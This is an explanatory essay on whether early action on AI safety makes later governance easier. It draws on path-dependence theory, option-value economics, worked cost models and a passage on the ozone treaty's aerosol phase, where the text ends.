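# Early pressure or costly delay: does acting early on AI safety make later governance easier?

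## The two claims and the theory behind them

AI governance is the laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements people use to try to steer how AI is developed and used. Much of the debate about it is over timing. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, improves from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and bring into force. Anyone who wants rules has to choose between pressing for them early, when there is little evidence, and waiting until the evidence is better but companies, investors and governments have built much more around the technology.

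People who favour early pressure tend to make two claims together. The first is that early leverage compounds. Leverage here is institutional, meaning the power of legislatures, regulators, courts, investors or staff to change what a developer does. On this view, even a weak first law makes a second easier to pass, because it leaves behind an office with a budget, officials who understand the subject and companies used to answering questions. The second claim is that delay entrenches existing practices. While nobody acts, firms invest in one way of doing things, customers come to depend on it and lobbies form to protect it, until changing course would cause more disruption than any government will accept.

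Either claim can be true without the other. An early law might found a small agency that grows into a strong one, in a country that could have founded an equally strong agency ten years later with the same money and effort. In that case early leverage compounds, but delay would only have meant ten years with less protection and would not have made later regulation harder. Alternatively, an industry might become a little more entrenched each year, while the legislature passes one early law, considers the matter settled and never returns to it. In that case delay does entrench the industry, but the early law achieves nothing beyond its own provisions.

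Sceptics have two replies. The first is that a government that waits can see which harms occur and write rules for those, a benefit economists call the option value of waiting. The second is that early rules can lock in errors, because a badly aimed rule gains defenders just as a good one does, including the officials who run it and the firms it happens to suit. If the firms a rule should restrain helped shape it, the result is regulatory capture.

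This last reply and the claims it answers both depend on early political steps persisting. If they didn't persist, early mistakes would be easy to fix and early successes would matter little. Someone who thinks early successes persist should think early mistakes do too, unless there is some reason for good steps to persist better than bad ones. The useful theory is therefore about what makes early steps persist.

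### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard statement of the timing problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows enough about its harms at that point to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

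Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which contains his answer to it. He did not think the problem was hopeless, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes the same point about AI. He argued that because foresight will fail, people should prefer technologies and decisions that they can correct. A decision is correctable when somebody would notice the mistake quickly and could fix it cheaply. He called the expense of fixing a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost beforehand, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes little. He also wanted people to keep several technical options open at once and to use many small units instead of a few huge ones.

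His example from energy planning shows how a system can lose this quality without anyone intending it. Planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build large central power stations to meet it. Consumers use more power because it is plentiful, so the forecast looks sound. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. He listed warning signs of inflexible technology, including long lead times, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. The remedy is to build small, flexible units, but these give up economies of scale.

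Collingridge's advice implies that a government deciding whether to regulate this year or in five years should also consider how easily it could revise its rules. An early rule that officials can amend in months is much less risky than one that takes a new act of parliament to change.

Genus and Stirling point out, however, that Collingridge never explained how the people a technology affects would gain real influence over decisions when more powerful interests oppose them. This is a gap in his advice, because those who want to keep a technology correctable must prevail early against firms that are mainly attracted by scale.

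The two halves of the dilemma, knowledge and control, also do not always change together. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on past technologies, treats what people knew and what they could control as separate conditions. It places diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technological capabilities among the risks that societies have found hardest to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description well. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, argues that ignorance is less of a problem because AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, so regulators do not start from nothing. It also cites early attempts to regulate cyberspace as examples of over-extension, which supports the sceptics' case.

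*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) simulates the social burden of AI under different policies. In the simulation, starting a year earlier cuts the burden by about 64%, and enforcing more efficiently cuts it by about 30%. But AI spreads faster than exponentially in the model, and acting early will help against anything that grows that way. The simulation illustrates the "costly delay" claim, though it can't be evidence for it until someone fits the model to real data.

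### Typewriters, urns and adopters

In path dependence, earlier events change which later outcomes are likely or affordable. The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), a short lecture by the economic historian Paul David, started a long dispute about it. By its account, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged his machine's keys by trial and error until its typebars clashed less often. The arms maker Remington took on the machine in 1873, and at the start of the 1880s there were hardly more than 5,000 of these keyboards in the United States. Rival machines soon appeared that had no typebars to jam. Some used a keyboard called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began offering QWERTY.

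David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which its inventors fitted to Remington's layout. A typist's training has to match the office's machine, so each new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and each new machine made the layout a better one to learn. This is an example of increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive. Rearranging a machine's keys had become cheap, but retraining a typist was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. The typists' training thus produced lock-in, a state in which leaving the current path is so difficult that actors stay on it even when they know a better one.

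David borrowed the Pólya urn from probability theory to show why small early events can matter so much. The urn starts with one red and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. We can then compare the effects of adding a single extra red ball at different moments.

| Balls in the urn | Red share before | Red share after one added red ball | Gain |
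|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 white | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 5 red, 5 white | 50% | 54.5% | 4.5 points |
| 50 red, 50 white | 50% | 50.5% | 0.5 points |

With *n* balls in the urn, half of them red, adding one red ball raises red's share by 1/(2(*n* + 1)). That increase is about 34 times as large at the start as it is when the urn holds 50 red balls and 50 others. Raising red's share to 66.7% takes one extra red ball at the start but 50 at the later stage. The chance that the next ball is red equals red's current share, so the share does not drift on average, and an early gain raises the expected long-run share by the same amount.

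But outcomes vary widely around these averages when the urn starts with few balls, and that matters for policy. Starting from one ball of each colour, the red share is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100%. If an extra red ball is added at the start, red still ends up in the minority one time in four. Starting from 50 of each, the share will very probably settle between 40% and 60%, whatever anyone does with a single ball. An early push therefore has a large average effect but doesn't reliably produce the intended outcome. The arithmetic is the same if the added ball represents a bad rule.

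The economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) addresses the same problem with a model of people choosing between two technologies. It differs from the urn in ways that bear on timing. Half the adopters naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people choose it. At first everyone takes the technology they naturally prefer, so A's lead rises and falls at random. But if one technology gets far enough ahead, even people who would naturally prefer the other choose it, and from then on its lead keeps growing.

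Puffert's survey of the field, *Path Dependence*, gives a version of Arthur's payoffs in which each adopter's favourite technology starts 2 points ahead and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 point to its payoff. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone who follows chooses it. Starting level, the market takes 441 adoptions on average to reach that lead. Until then, one extra adopter for A raises A's chance of winning by 1 in 42, or about 2.4 percentage points, whether that adopter is the tenth or the three-hundredth. After that, an extra adopter has no effect on which technology wins.

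So the urn and Arthur's adoption model support different advice. In the urn, each draw reduces the effect a new push can have, the share can settle at any level, and no moment is decisive, so the advice is to act early. In Arthur's model, a push keeps its value until the market crosses a threshold, and then one technology takes the whole market. The advice there is closer to "act before the threshold", which is hard to follow when nobody can see where the threshold lies. Arthur concluded that small subsidies given late will not revive the losing technology, and that subsidies large enough to work will drive out the winner.

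Arthur also made clear that many markets do not behave like this. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites, so it shares the market with other sources. Two technologies with increasing returns can also coexist if the gains from wider use level off soon enough. Sceptics who warn that early AI rules use up political goodwill before it is needed are saying that governance has diminishing returns, like hydroelectric power, because a first law leaves less goodwill for a second. Arthur's mathematics cannot settle which kind of returns AI rules have, so we have to look at actual cases.

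### How rare is harmful lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought David and Arthur had greatly overstated the importance of path dependence. Puffert wrote the fullest account of the debate, but he is a party to it. He was David's research assistant on the QWERTY lecture and defends path dependence, though he concedes a good deal to the critics.

In a second example of Arthur's, technology A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives only 4, but B improves three times as fast and overtakes A after 30 adoptions. If each newcomer looks only at today's payoff, everyone picks A forever, and in the long run their total payoff is lower than if they had all picked B. Liebowitz and Margolis made the theoretical objection that people look ahead, and that whoever owns B can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Bad lock-in therefore requires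 a failure of foresight or coordination, and profit-seekers work hard to overcome both.

Liebowitz and Margolis went on to sort path dependence into three degrees. In the first, earlier events determine the outcome, but nothing is lost. In the second, people regret the outcome, but either they could not have foreseen it or it is not worth fixing. Only in the third did people miss a better outcome that was achievable and worth the effort. They doubted that third-degree cases were common and said that nobody had demonstrated one.

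The most famous case of harmful lock-in, the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, is a weak one. David had relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage for Dvorak of 2 to 6% at most. Puffert prefers an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but concedes that retraining would probably not be worthwhile. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finding that each keyboard in the QWERTY family was a highly efficient adaptation to its users' needs.

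The defenders' best reply is that people lack foresight when a technology is new, so a market can settle on one technology before anyone knows how well the alternatives would have performed. In a later essay, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David argued that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics had assumed. Puffert reports that David found the notion of third-degree path dependence incoherent on close inspection.

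British coal wagons are a better example than the keyboard. The railways went on hauling coal in tiny, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott, whose figures Puffert reports, calculated that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut the relevant operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But the collieries owned many of the old wagons, and regulation required the railways to carry them or pay heavy compensation. No single railway could profit by going first. The wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised both industries. The example may still not meet the strict test, as Puffert admits, because Scott did not count the cost of changing the ownership rules sooner.

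The objection does not rule out lock-in, but it raises the standard of proof for anyone who claims it in AI. They have to show that a better arrangement was available at a cost people would have accepted, not only that the existing one is old, disliked and expensive to change. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, similarly complains that scholars have stretched the term to cover almost any process in which someone can find increasing returns.

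### From markets to politics

The ways of escaping lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis describe depend on prices and ownership, and politics has little of either. Nobody owns a better law, so nobody can sell it at a loss until it catches on. The political scientist Paul Pierson built on this difference. A Sunlight Foundation summary, *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008), lists four features that he thinks make politics especially prone to self-reinforcement. Political action is collective, so joining a cause is worthwhile only if others join too. Politics is dense with institutions, and people plan their lives around them. People in authority can use it to enlarge their own power. Politics is also so complex and opaque that people struggle to tell which policy caused which result, which lets mistakes persist. Pierson concluded in *Increasing returns, path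 dependence, and the study of politics* (2000) that timing and sequence matter, that small events can have large consequences, and that some courses become almost impossible to reverse.

Other political scientists think this account borrows too much from the keyboard case. Kathleen Thelen has objected that it makes the beginning too open and what follows too fixed. Institutions keep changing, and those who lose early keep contesting them. The urn model leaves out opponents who respond to one side's gains by pushing back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, emphasises this point for AI, listing mobilisation and counter-mobilisation alongside lock-in as forces that can redirect its course. An early campaign may build a movement but also prompt its opponents to organise and defeat it.

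Three ideas from this literature recur in arguments about AI.

A critical juncture is a short period in which choices are unusually open and their effects unusually lasting. One example was the award of the contract for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. George Stephenson won the contract and laid the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he was used to that width from a coal tramway, although his rivals had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge. Puffert notes that many engineers would choose a broader gauge today but do not think conversion is worth the expense.

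Policy feedback is the effect of an adopted policy on the groups, agencies and expectations that shape later policy. The US Social Security Act of 1935 funded old-age pensions from workers' payroll contributions. Workers came to regard the pensions as earned, and retired people became a large and attentive block of voters, so later politicians found the scheme far easier to enlarge than to cut. Feedback is just as strong when the policy is poor. The rules that kept Britain's coal wagons in use began in the mid-nineteenth century as reasonable protection for the wagons' owners, who still had an interest in defending those rules in the twentieth.

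A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that draws public and political attention to a problem. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused thousands of severe birth defects. A drug bill sponsored by Senator Estes Kefauver, the product of years of hearings, had stalled in Congress. The thalidomide news brought enough votes to pass a reworked version that October, which required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective. The United States had largely escaped the disaster because an official at the Food and Drug Administration had withheld approval, using powers from a 1938 law that also followed a poisoning scandal.

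### The evidence dilemma

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the timing problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too soon or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Governments commissioned the report, a regular scientific review, at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It makes no policy recommendations and takes no side.

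The argument by Bengio and colleagues resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the main risk of waiting is different. Collingridge's concern is losing control, whereas theirs is mainly exposure to harm in the meantime, which could be serious even if control remained as easy as ever. Either risk can support an argument for acting early, but only loss of control involves lock-in.

The review offers evidence for both sides. Its example of a rule that may become outdated is the compute threshold, which puts extra duties on a developer whose model used more than a set amount of computing power in training. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power while the model works out an answer, and a training threshold does not count that. But Bengio and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that waiting brings knowledge by itself. Developers know what data they used, what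 safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use. A legislature that simply waits five years may therefore learn much less than the companies do. Some early rules, such as duties to report incidents, exist largely to produce the evidence that sceptics want to wait for, though Bengio and colleagues think it is too soon to judge the existing ones.

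### Five questions for any case

Theory shows that both claims and both replies can be true. How often each one holds is a historical question, and because history is easy to read selectively, it helps to ask the same questions about every episode.

1. **What did people know when they acted?** A rule that looks wise or foolish now may have been a guess at the time, and the sceptics' case depends on how good the guesses were.
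2. **Did the first step make the next one easier, and how?** Two laws in a row prove little. There has to be a route from one to the other, such as an agency, a coalition or a body of data that the second law needed and the first had created.
3. **What did delay make harder?** Where possible the answer should be a quantity, in money, years or lost votes, and it should separate harm suffered while waiting from a rise in the cost of changing course.
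4. **Could anyone tighten or loosen the rules later?** This is Collingridge's test, and it applies to good rules and bad ones alike.
5. **What else explains the outcome?** A cheap substitute, a change of government or a well-timed accident can make early action look cleverer than it was, or delay look more harmful.

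## When acting early beats waiting: a worked model

Sceptics who want governments to wait on AI are using an argument that economists first made in defence of wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered a planner who can either develop a tract of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, when its value as wilderness is clearer. The same year, Claude Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), reached a similar conclusion about a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which replaces an uncertain future value with its average, take the irreversible step too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

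The option value of waiting is the gain from keeping the choice open. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140 either way. A planner who waits to find out keeps the forest in the first case and clears it in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, that planner gets 230 on average, against 190 for one who promises at the start to keep the forest.

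Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) stressed that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns more by waiting. There is little evidence on how much it is worth in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value strengthened the case for conservation but mattered much less than ordinary disputes about what a forest is worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, respondents put the cost of losing a year in which to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up.

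Arrow and Fisher argued for restraining land developers. Their argument could equally support restraining companies that release AI, because a release may be impossible to undo, like a road through a forest. Sceptics of early rules instead use it to argue for restraining the regulator. Which use is stronger depends on whether the rule or the harm is harder to undo.

### Pindyck's two irreversibilities

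In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), the economist Robert Pindyck models two kinds of irreversibility together. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't recover the money if the smoke proves harmless, which favours waiting, but pollution can last for generations, which favours acting now. Pindyck argues that because these effects oppose each other, we have to estimate the size of each before we can decide when to act.

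*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) models the choice of when to act on an invented pollutant. A policy that ends all emissions costs $2 billion. Each ton of the pollutant now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years people will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, adopting the policy at once is worthwhile, with a net gain of $0.5 billion. If waiting is also an option, the answer depends on the details.

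| Version of Pindyck's example | Cost of committing now | Benefit of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution fades by 2% a year | $1.330bn | $1.243bn | Wait |
| Pollution fades by 1% a year | $1.330bn | $1.492bn | Act now |
| Fades by 2%, but 90% of the policy's cost is recoverable | $0.726bn | $0.824bn | Act now |
| Fades by 2%, but damage will prove to be $0 or $40 | $1.330bn | $0.824bn | Wait |

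In the bottom row, waiting has become more attractive even though the worst case is worse. The average damage is still $20, and a government would adopt the policy in the bad case even if it waited, so it could regret acting early only in the good case. Pindyck called this a "good news principle". A frightening worst case is therefore not enough, on its own, to justify acting before the evidence arrives. The case for acting early depends on how much of the damage will be irreparable by then.

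Pindyck added that real policies carry large political sunk costs, since they are hard to adopt and hard to change once in place. He thought this kind of permanence was often built into environmental policy. If AI laws are similar, the row in which a government recovers 90% of its costs is optimistic.

### An example with a dangerous technology

The same reasoning applies to a new technology that may be dangerous. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.1, and the danger would cause 1,000 units of harm if uncontrolled. A government can adopt an early rule now, which costs 10 units and prevents the harm. Or it can wait until the danger is confirmed or ruled out, and adopt a late rule only if it is confirmed. The late rule costs 15, because firms have more to rebuild by then. Delay also makes a share *u* of the harm unavoidable.

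Acting early costs 10 for certain. Waiting costs, on average,

0.1 × (15 + 1,000*u*) = 1.5 + 100*u*.

Acting early therefore costs less when 100*u* exceeds 8.5, or when *u* is above 8.5%. If delay would make less than 8.5% of the harm impossible to prevent, the government should wait, even though the late rule costs 1.5 times as much as the early one and the possible harm is 100 times the early rule's cost.

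Two changes to the model move this threshold substantially. First, suppose the government can recover half the cost of the early rule if the technology proves safe, perhaps because the rule expires and firms can redeploy their compliance staff. The technology has a 90% chance of being safe, so the expected cost of acting early falls from 10 to 5.5, and the threshold to 4%.

Suppose instead that officials write the early rule before they understand the danger. The rule prevents only half of the harm that delay would make unavoidable, and the government must still pay for the late rule if the danger is real. Acting early then costs 10 + 0.1 × (15 + 500*u*) and beats waiting only when *u* exceeds 20%.

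| Early rule | Average cost of acting early | Acting early wins when *u* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Works fully, nothing recoverable | 10 | 8.5% |
| Works fully, half recoverable if safe | 5.5 | 4% |
| Written blind, nothing recoverable | 11.5 + 50*u* | 20% |
| Written blind, half recoverable if safe | 7 + 50*u* | 11% |

A blind rule that officials can withdraw with little loss comes fairly close in value to a well-aimed rule that they can't withdraw so easily. This gives a rough measure of the value of Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct. But a blind rule with no recoverable cost that prevented only a tenth of the otherwise unavoidable harm would not be worth adopting at any value of *u*.

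The thresholds depend heavily on the probability of danger. If that probability is 1% instead of 10%, the basic threshold is 98.5%, so waiting is nearly always right. If it is 50%, the threshold is 0.5%, and waiting is nearly always wrong. Two people who agree on all the costs and harms can therefore reach opposite conclusions about timing if one thinks danger is much more likely than the other does.

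The example also separates two versions of the claim that delay entrenches existing practices. The first, that later rules cost more, is weak because the government pays for the late rule only one time in ten. If delay made none of the harm unavoidable, the late rule would have to cost 100, ten times as much as the early one, before its price alone justified acting early. The second is that the late rule may never come, because an industry has grown strong enough to block it. Even a 9% chance of that makes acting early the better choice, although all of the harm was still physically avoidable. Someone arguing against delay should therefore focus less on showing that regulation gets more expensive and more on showing that it can become impossible.

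Missed evidence has the same effect as a blocked law. The example assumes that the truth is clear by the second period, but the review by Bengio and colleagues gives reasons to doubt this for AI, since developers keep much of what they know private. If the government learned nothing by waiting, it would face the same gamble later at a cost of 15 instead of 10, so it should have acted at the start.

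### What the example leaves out

The model's largest omission is political feedback. Steven Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025) describes regulation as a race between policymakers and a new interest group whose political standing rises as its industry grows. Each year of delay would then raise the chance that a law is blocked. But feedback can also work against early action. In the example, the early rule proves unnecessary nine times in ten, and a legislature that has acted on a false alarm may be slower to act on the next warning.

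If foreign developers would cause 40% of the harm whatever this government did, the threshold would rise from 8.5% to about 14%, because neither of the government's rules could reduce that part. An early rule that foreign governments copied would lower the threshold.

The example also ignores the benefits people forgo when a rule slows a useful technology. Each unit of lost benefit raises the threshold by one percentage point. A rule that cost 10 to run but also held back medicines and other goods worth 50 would beat waiting only if delay made more than 58.5% of the harm impossible to prevent. So the case for early rules is much stronger for cheap duties such as incident reporting than for measures that hold up the technology as a whole.

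A government can also choose something between waiting and adopting the full rule. Suppose *u* is 8%, so that waiting costs 9.5 and narrowly beats acting. If the government instead spent 2 now on inspectors, testing laboratories and draft powers, it could respond faster and halve the unavoidable share. Its average cost would be 7.5, lower than with either waiting or the full rule. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, similarly argues that building governance capacity now is justified for optimists and pessimists alike. The arithmetic supports this argument only if the capacity is cheap and speeds up the response, and neither would be true of an agency that the industry had captured in the meantime.

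### How fast should an economy adopt a risky technology?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a related question about AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some of the sectors using it can't give it up, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

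Nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the model's numerical example, the starting probability is 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it.

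Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should adopt such a technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up later. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. By their formula, no sector should use the technology for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growth case and the first 9 years in the faster-growth case.

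In the model, a better technology should be adopted more slowly, but only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. One reason is that the potential damage grows with the technology's capabilities. The other is that when most of the technology's value lies far in the future, a few years' delay loses little of it, while a disaster could ruin all of it. If the harm would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

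Private firms in this model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, as when disinformation is ruinous for a democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems. Where that is impractical, a government can still improve on doing nothing by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. These rules start strict and loosen as evidence suggests the risk is lower. Advocates of early leverage usually want the reverse, a weak first law that leads to stronger ones, so they can cite Acemoglu and Lensman for acting early but not for starting with a weak law.

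The main objection is that, in the model, time alone reveals the danger, even if nobody uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), calls this "lab learning" and thinks that many of AI's harms will show up only in use. Suppose that using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1 but does damage of 4 if AI is harmful, which has a probability of 30%. The expected damage is 1.2, so one period of use loses 0.2 on average, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can drop a harmful technology, they will keep using it only in the 70% of cases where it is safe. They then gain 0.7 on average in the next period, for a total gain of 0.5 over the two periods. If they can't drop it, they lose 0.2 on average in each period. Gans accepts that irreversibility restores a reason for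 caution, though even then a partial release can be worth the risk for what it reveals.

I think this objection is good for some harms and poor for others. A summary of Gans's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* (Economic Policy) mentions misinformation, disrupted education and lost jobs, which should appear gradually and leave people time to respond. Using AI is a poor way to learn about dangers whose first clear sign is the catastrophe itself. Acemoglu and Lensman also doubt that even the ordinary harms are reversible, and suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots after learning that chatbots harm students.

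Gans goes further in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), finding that holding firms liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability makes firms weigh risks that only they can see, but it does little where the damage exceeds what a firm could pay. Gans also concedes that one design can get so far ahead that switching becomes costly. His example is the light-water nuclear reactor, which became established partly because the US Navy chose it for its submarines, although heavy-water reactors were at first cheaper to run and probably safer.

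The model's numbers have weaknesses too. Acemoglu and Lensman took a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, about 10%, and doubled it to cover lesser disasters. They also had to assume that growth stays below the 4% rate at which people discount the future, since otherwise the discounted total of future output is infinite and the model breaks down. The forecasts they drew on included an extra 3.6 percentage points of annual growth, which would push growth past that limit. Their timetable is therefore less useful the faster one expects AI to progress. They urge caution about their conclusions and note that if regulation could prevent misuse directly, faster adoption might be best.

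Their timetable is also out of date. As Gans notes, ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, so nobody can now choose to begin by not using AI for a decade. It is still undecided how quickly AI will enter the sectors where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

### Which work to do early

The models so far treat acting early as a single decision. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord divided it into kinds of work. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord asked when an hour spent on reducing such a risk does the most good if the danger is decades away.

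One argument for working later is that people foresee the distant future poorly, so early research may address a version of the danger that never arrives. An hour of research close to the event is more likely to address the real problem. Sceptics make the same point about rules written before the danger is understood.

Ord gave four reasons to start early. Early work can set a field's course while changing direction is still easy. It can build skills and knowledge that make later work more productive. It can also help the field grow. If a field doubles in size every four years and an extra person adds to that growth in proportion, one extra person twelve years before the danger becomes eight by the time it arrives. Finally, some research has serial depth, meaning each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand people in the final year cannot make up for a late start. Ord advised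 spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most of the work on specific risks until later.

For AI governance, this suggests training officials and founding institutions before writing detailed technical rules. But the schedule depends on knowing roughly when the danger will come. Ord's decade of preparation ended in 2024, and his later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. If the date might be near, some of the work planned for later has to start now, alongside the training and recruiting. Recruiting more people also helps only if they still share the purpose the founders recruited them for.

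In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), David Thorstad challenges the premise behind such planning more than its timing. He extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In its simplest form, every century carries the same risk of extinction, and every century that people survive adds the same value. Eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century of value, however high the risk was, because the survivors still face the same risk in the next century. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. Anyone who claims more for early work has to show that its effects last or that the danger will pass.

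### Can early effects last?

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, responds in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) to the objection that nothing people do now to improve the distant future, except preventing extinction, will avoid "washing out". He argues that several developments could make the effects of present choices extremely persistent, and that these developments are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today.

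The first item on MacAskill's list is institutions that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) would enforce. Human rulers die, and their successors reinterpret what they inherit. But the owners of an AI system could copy it exactly and check each copy against the original, so a constitution entrusted to it might stay the same for as long as the machines ran. MacAskill also lists a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to alter themselves in lasting ways. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he says he is not very confident that these things will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to make steering them very valuable.

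This claim is much stronger than the claim that keyboards or railway gauges are path dependent, and it has less historical support. Kathleen Thelen's objection to Pierson applies here too: the losers from an early settlement keep contesting it, and past rulers who expected permanence were mostly wrong. MacAskill has to answer that AI would remove the causes of turnover. That could be true, but it is a prediction about machines nobody has built, and evidence from past institutions can't confirm it.

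Someone could also accept all of MacAskill's mechanisms and still doubt that work done today affects them predictably. Persistence makes a choice matter more, but it doesn't make choosing well easier. Any single early push may still fail, as in the urn model, but MacAskill's argument depends on early efforts having good effects on average. That requires people to be able to tell in advance which institutions would be better.

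If he is right about permanence, it also makes a mistaken rule more harmful. A government that handed enforcement of its first AI law to systems that nobody could later overrule could never undo any of the harm from an error. His argument therefore supports early limits on what anyone can make permanent more strongly than it supports early rules about how AI should behave.

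## The ozone layer: a weak treaty that was tightened

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is probably the best historical case for starting with a weak rule and strengthening it later. Its first version committed industrial countries to halving their use of a few chemicals within about 12 years. In 1992 they agreed to stop using those chemicals almost entirely by 1996. But the treaty came 13 years after the scientific warning, and for several of those years the campaign for controls lost ground.

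A layer of ozone, a form of oxygen, sits high in the atmosphere and absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants such as ammonia. By the 1970s manufacturers were also using them to propel aerosol sprays, clean electronics and make foam. They suited these uses because they hardly react with anything near the ground.

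### The warning and the aerosol ban

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability made CFCs dangerous. CFCs would survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The prediction was based on calculations, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs.

Later that year the two called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) reports that consumer boycotts followed, and that these aerosols made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976. Shoppers could easily switch to a roll-on or a pump spray. Richard Benedick, who later led the American treaty negotiators, estimated that the US spray-can market fell by nearly two-thirds before any federal rule.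 In June 1975 the household-products company SC Johnson gave up CFC propellants and Oregon passed the first state ban. Federal agencies announced a ban on nearly all CFC aerosols in March 1978, and it took effect in stages from that October. Canada and a few Nordic countries also acted.

Consumers and manufacturers had therefore brought about much of the fall in CFC use before the ban. The law stopped those firms from going back to CFCs and made the remaining firms switch.

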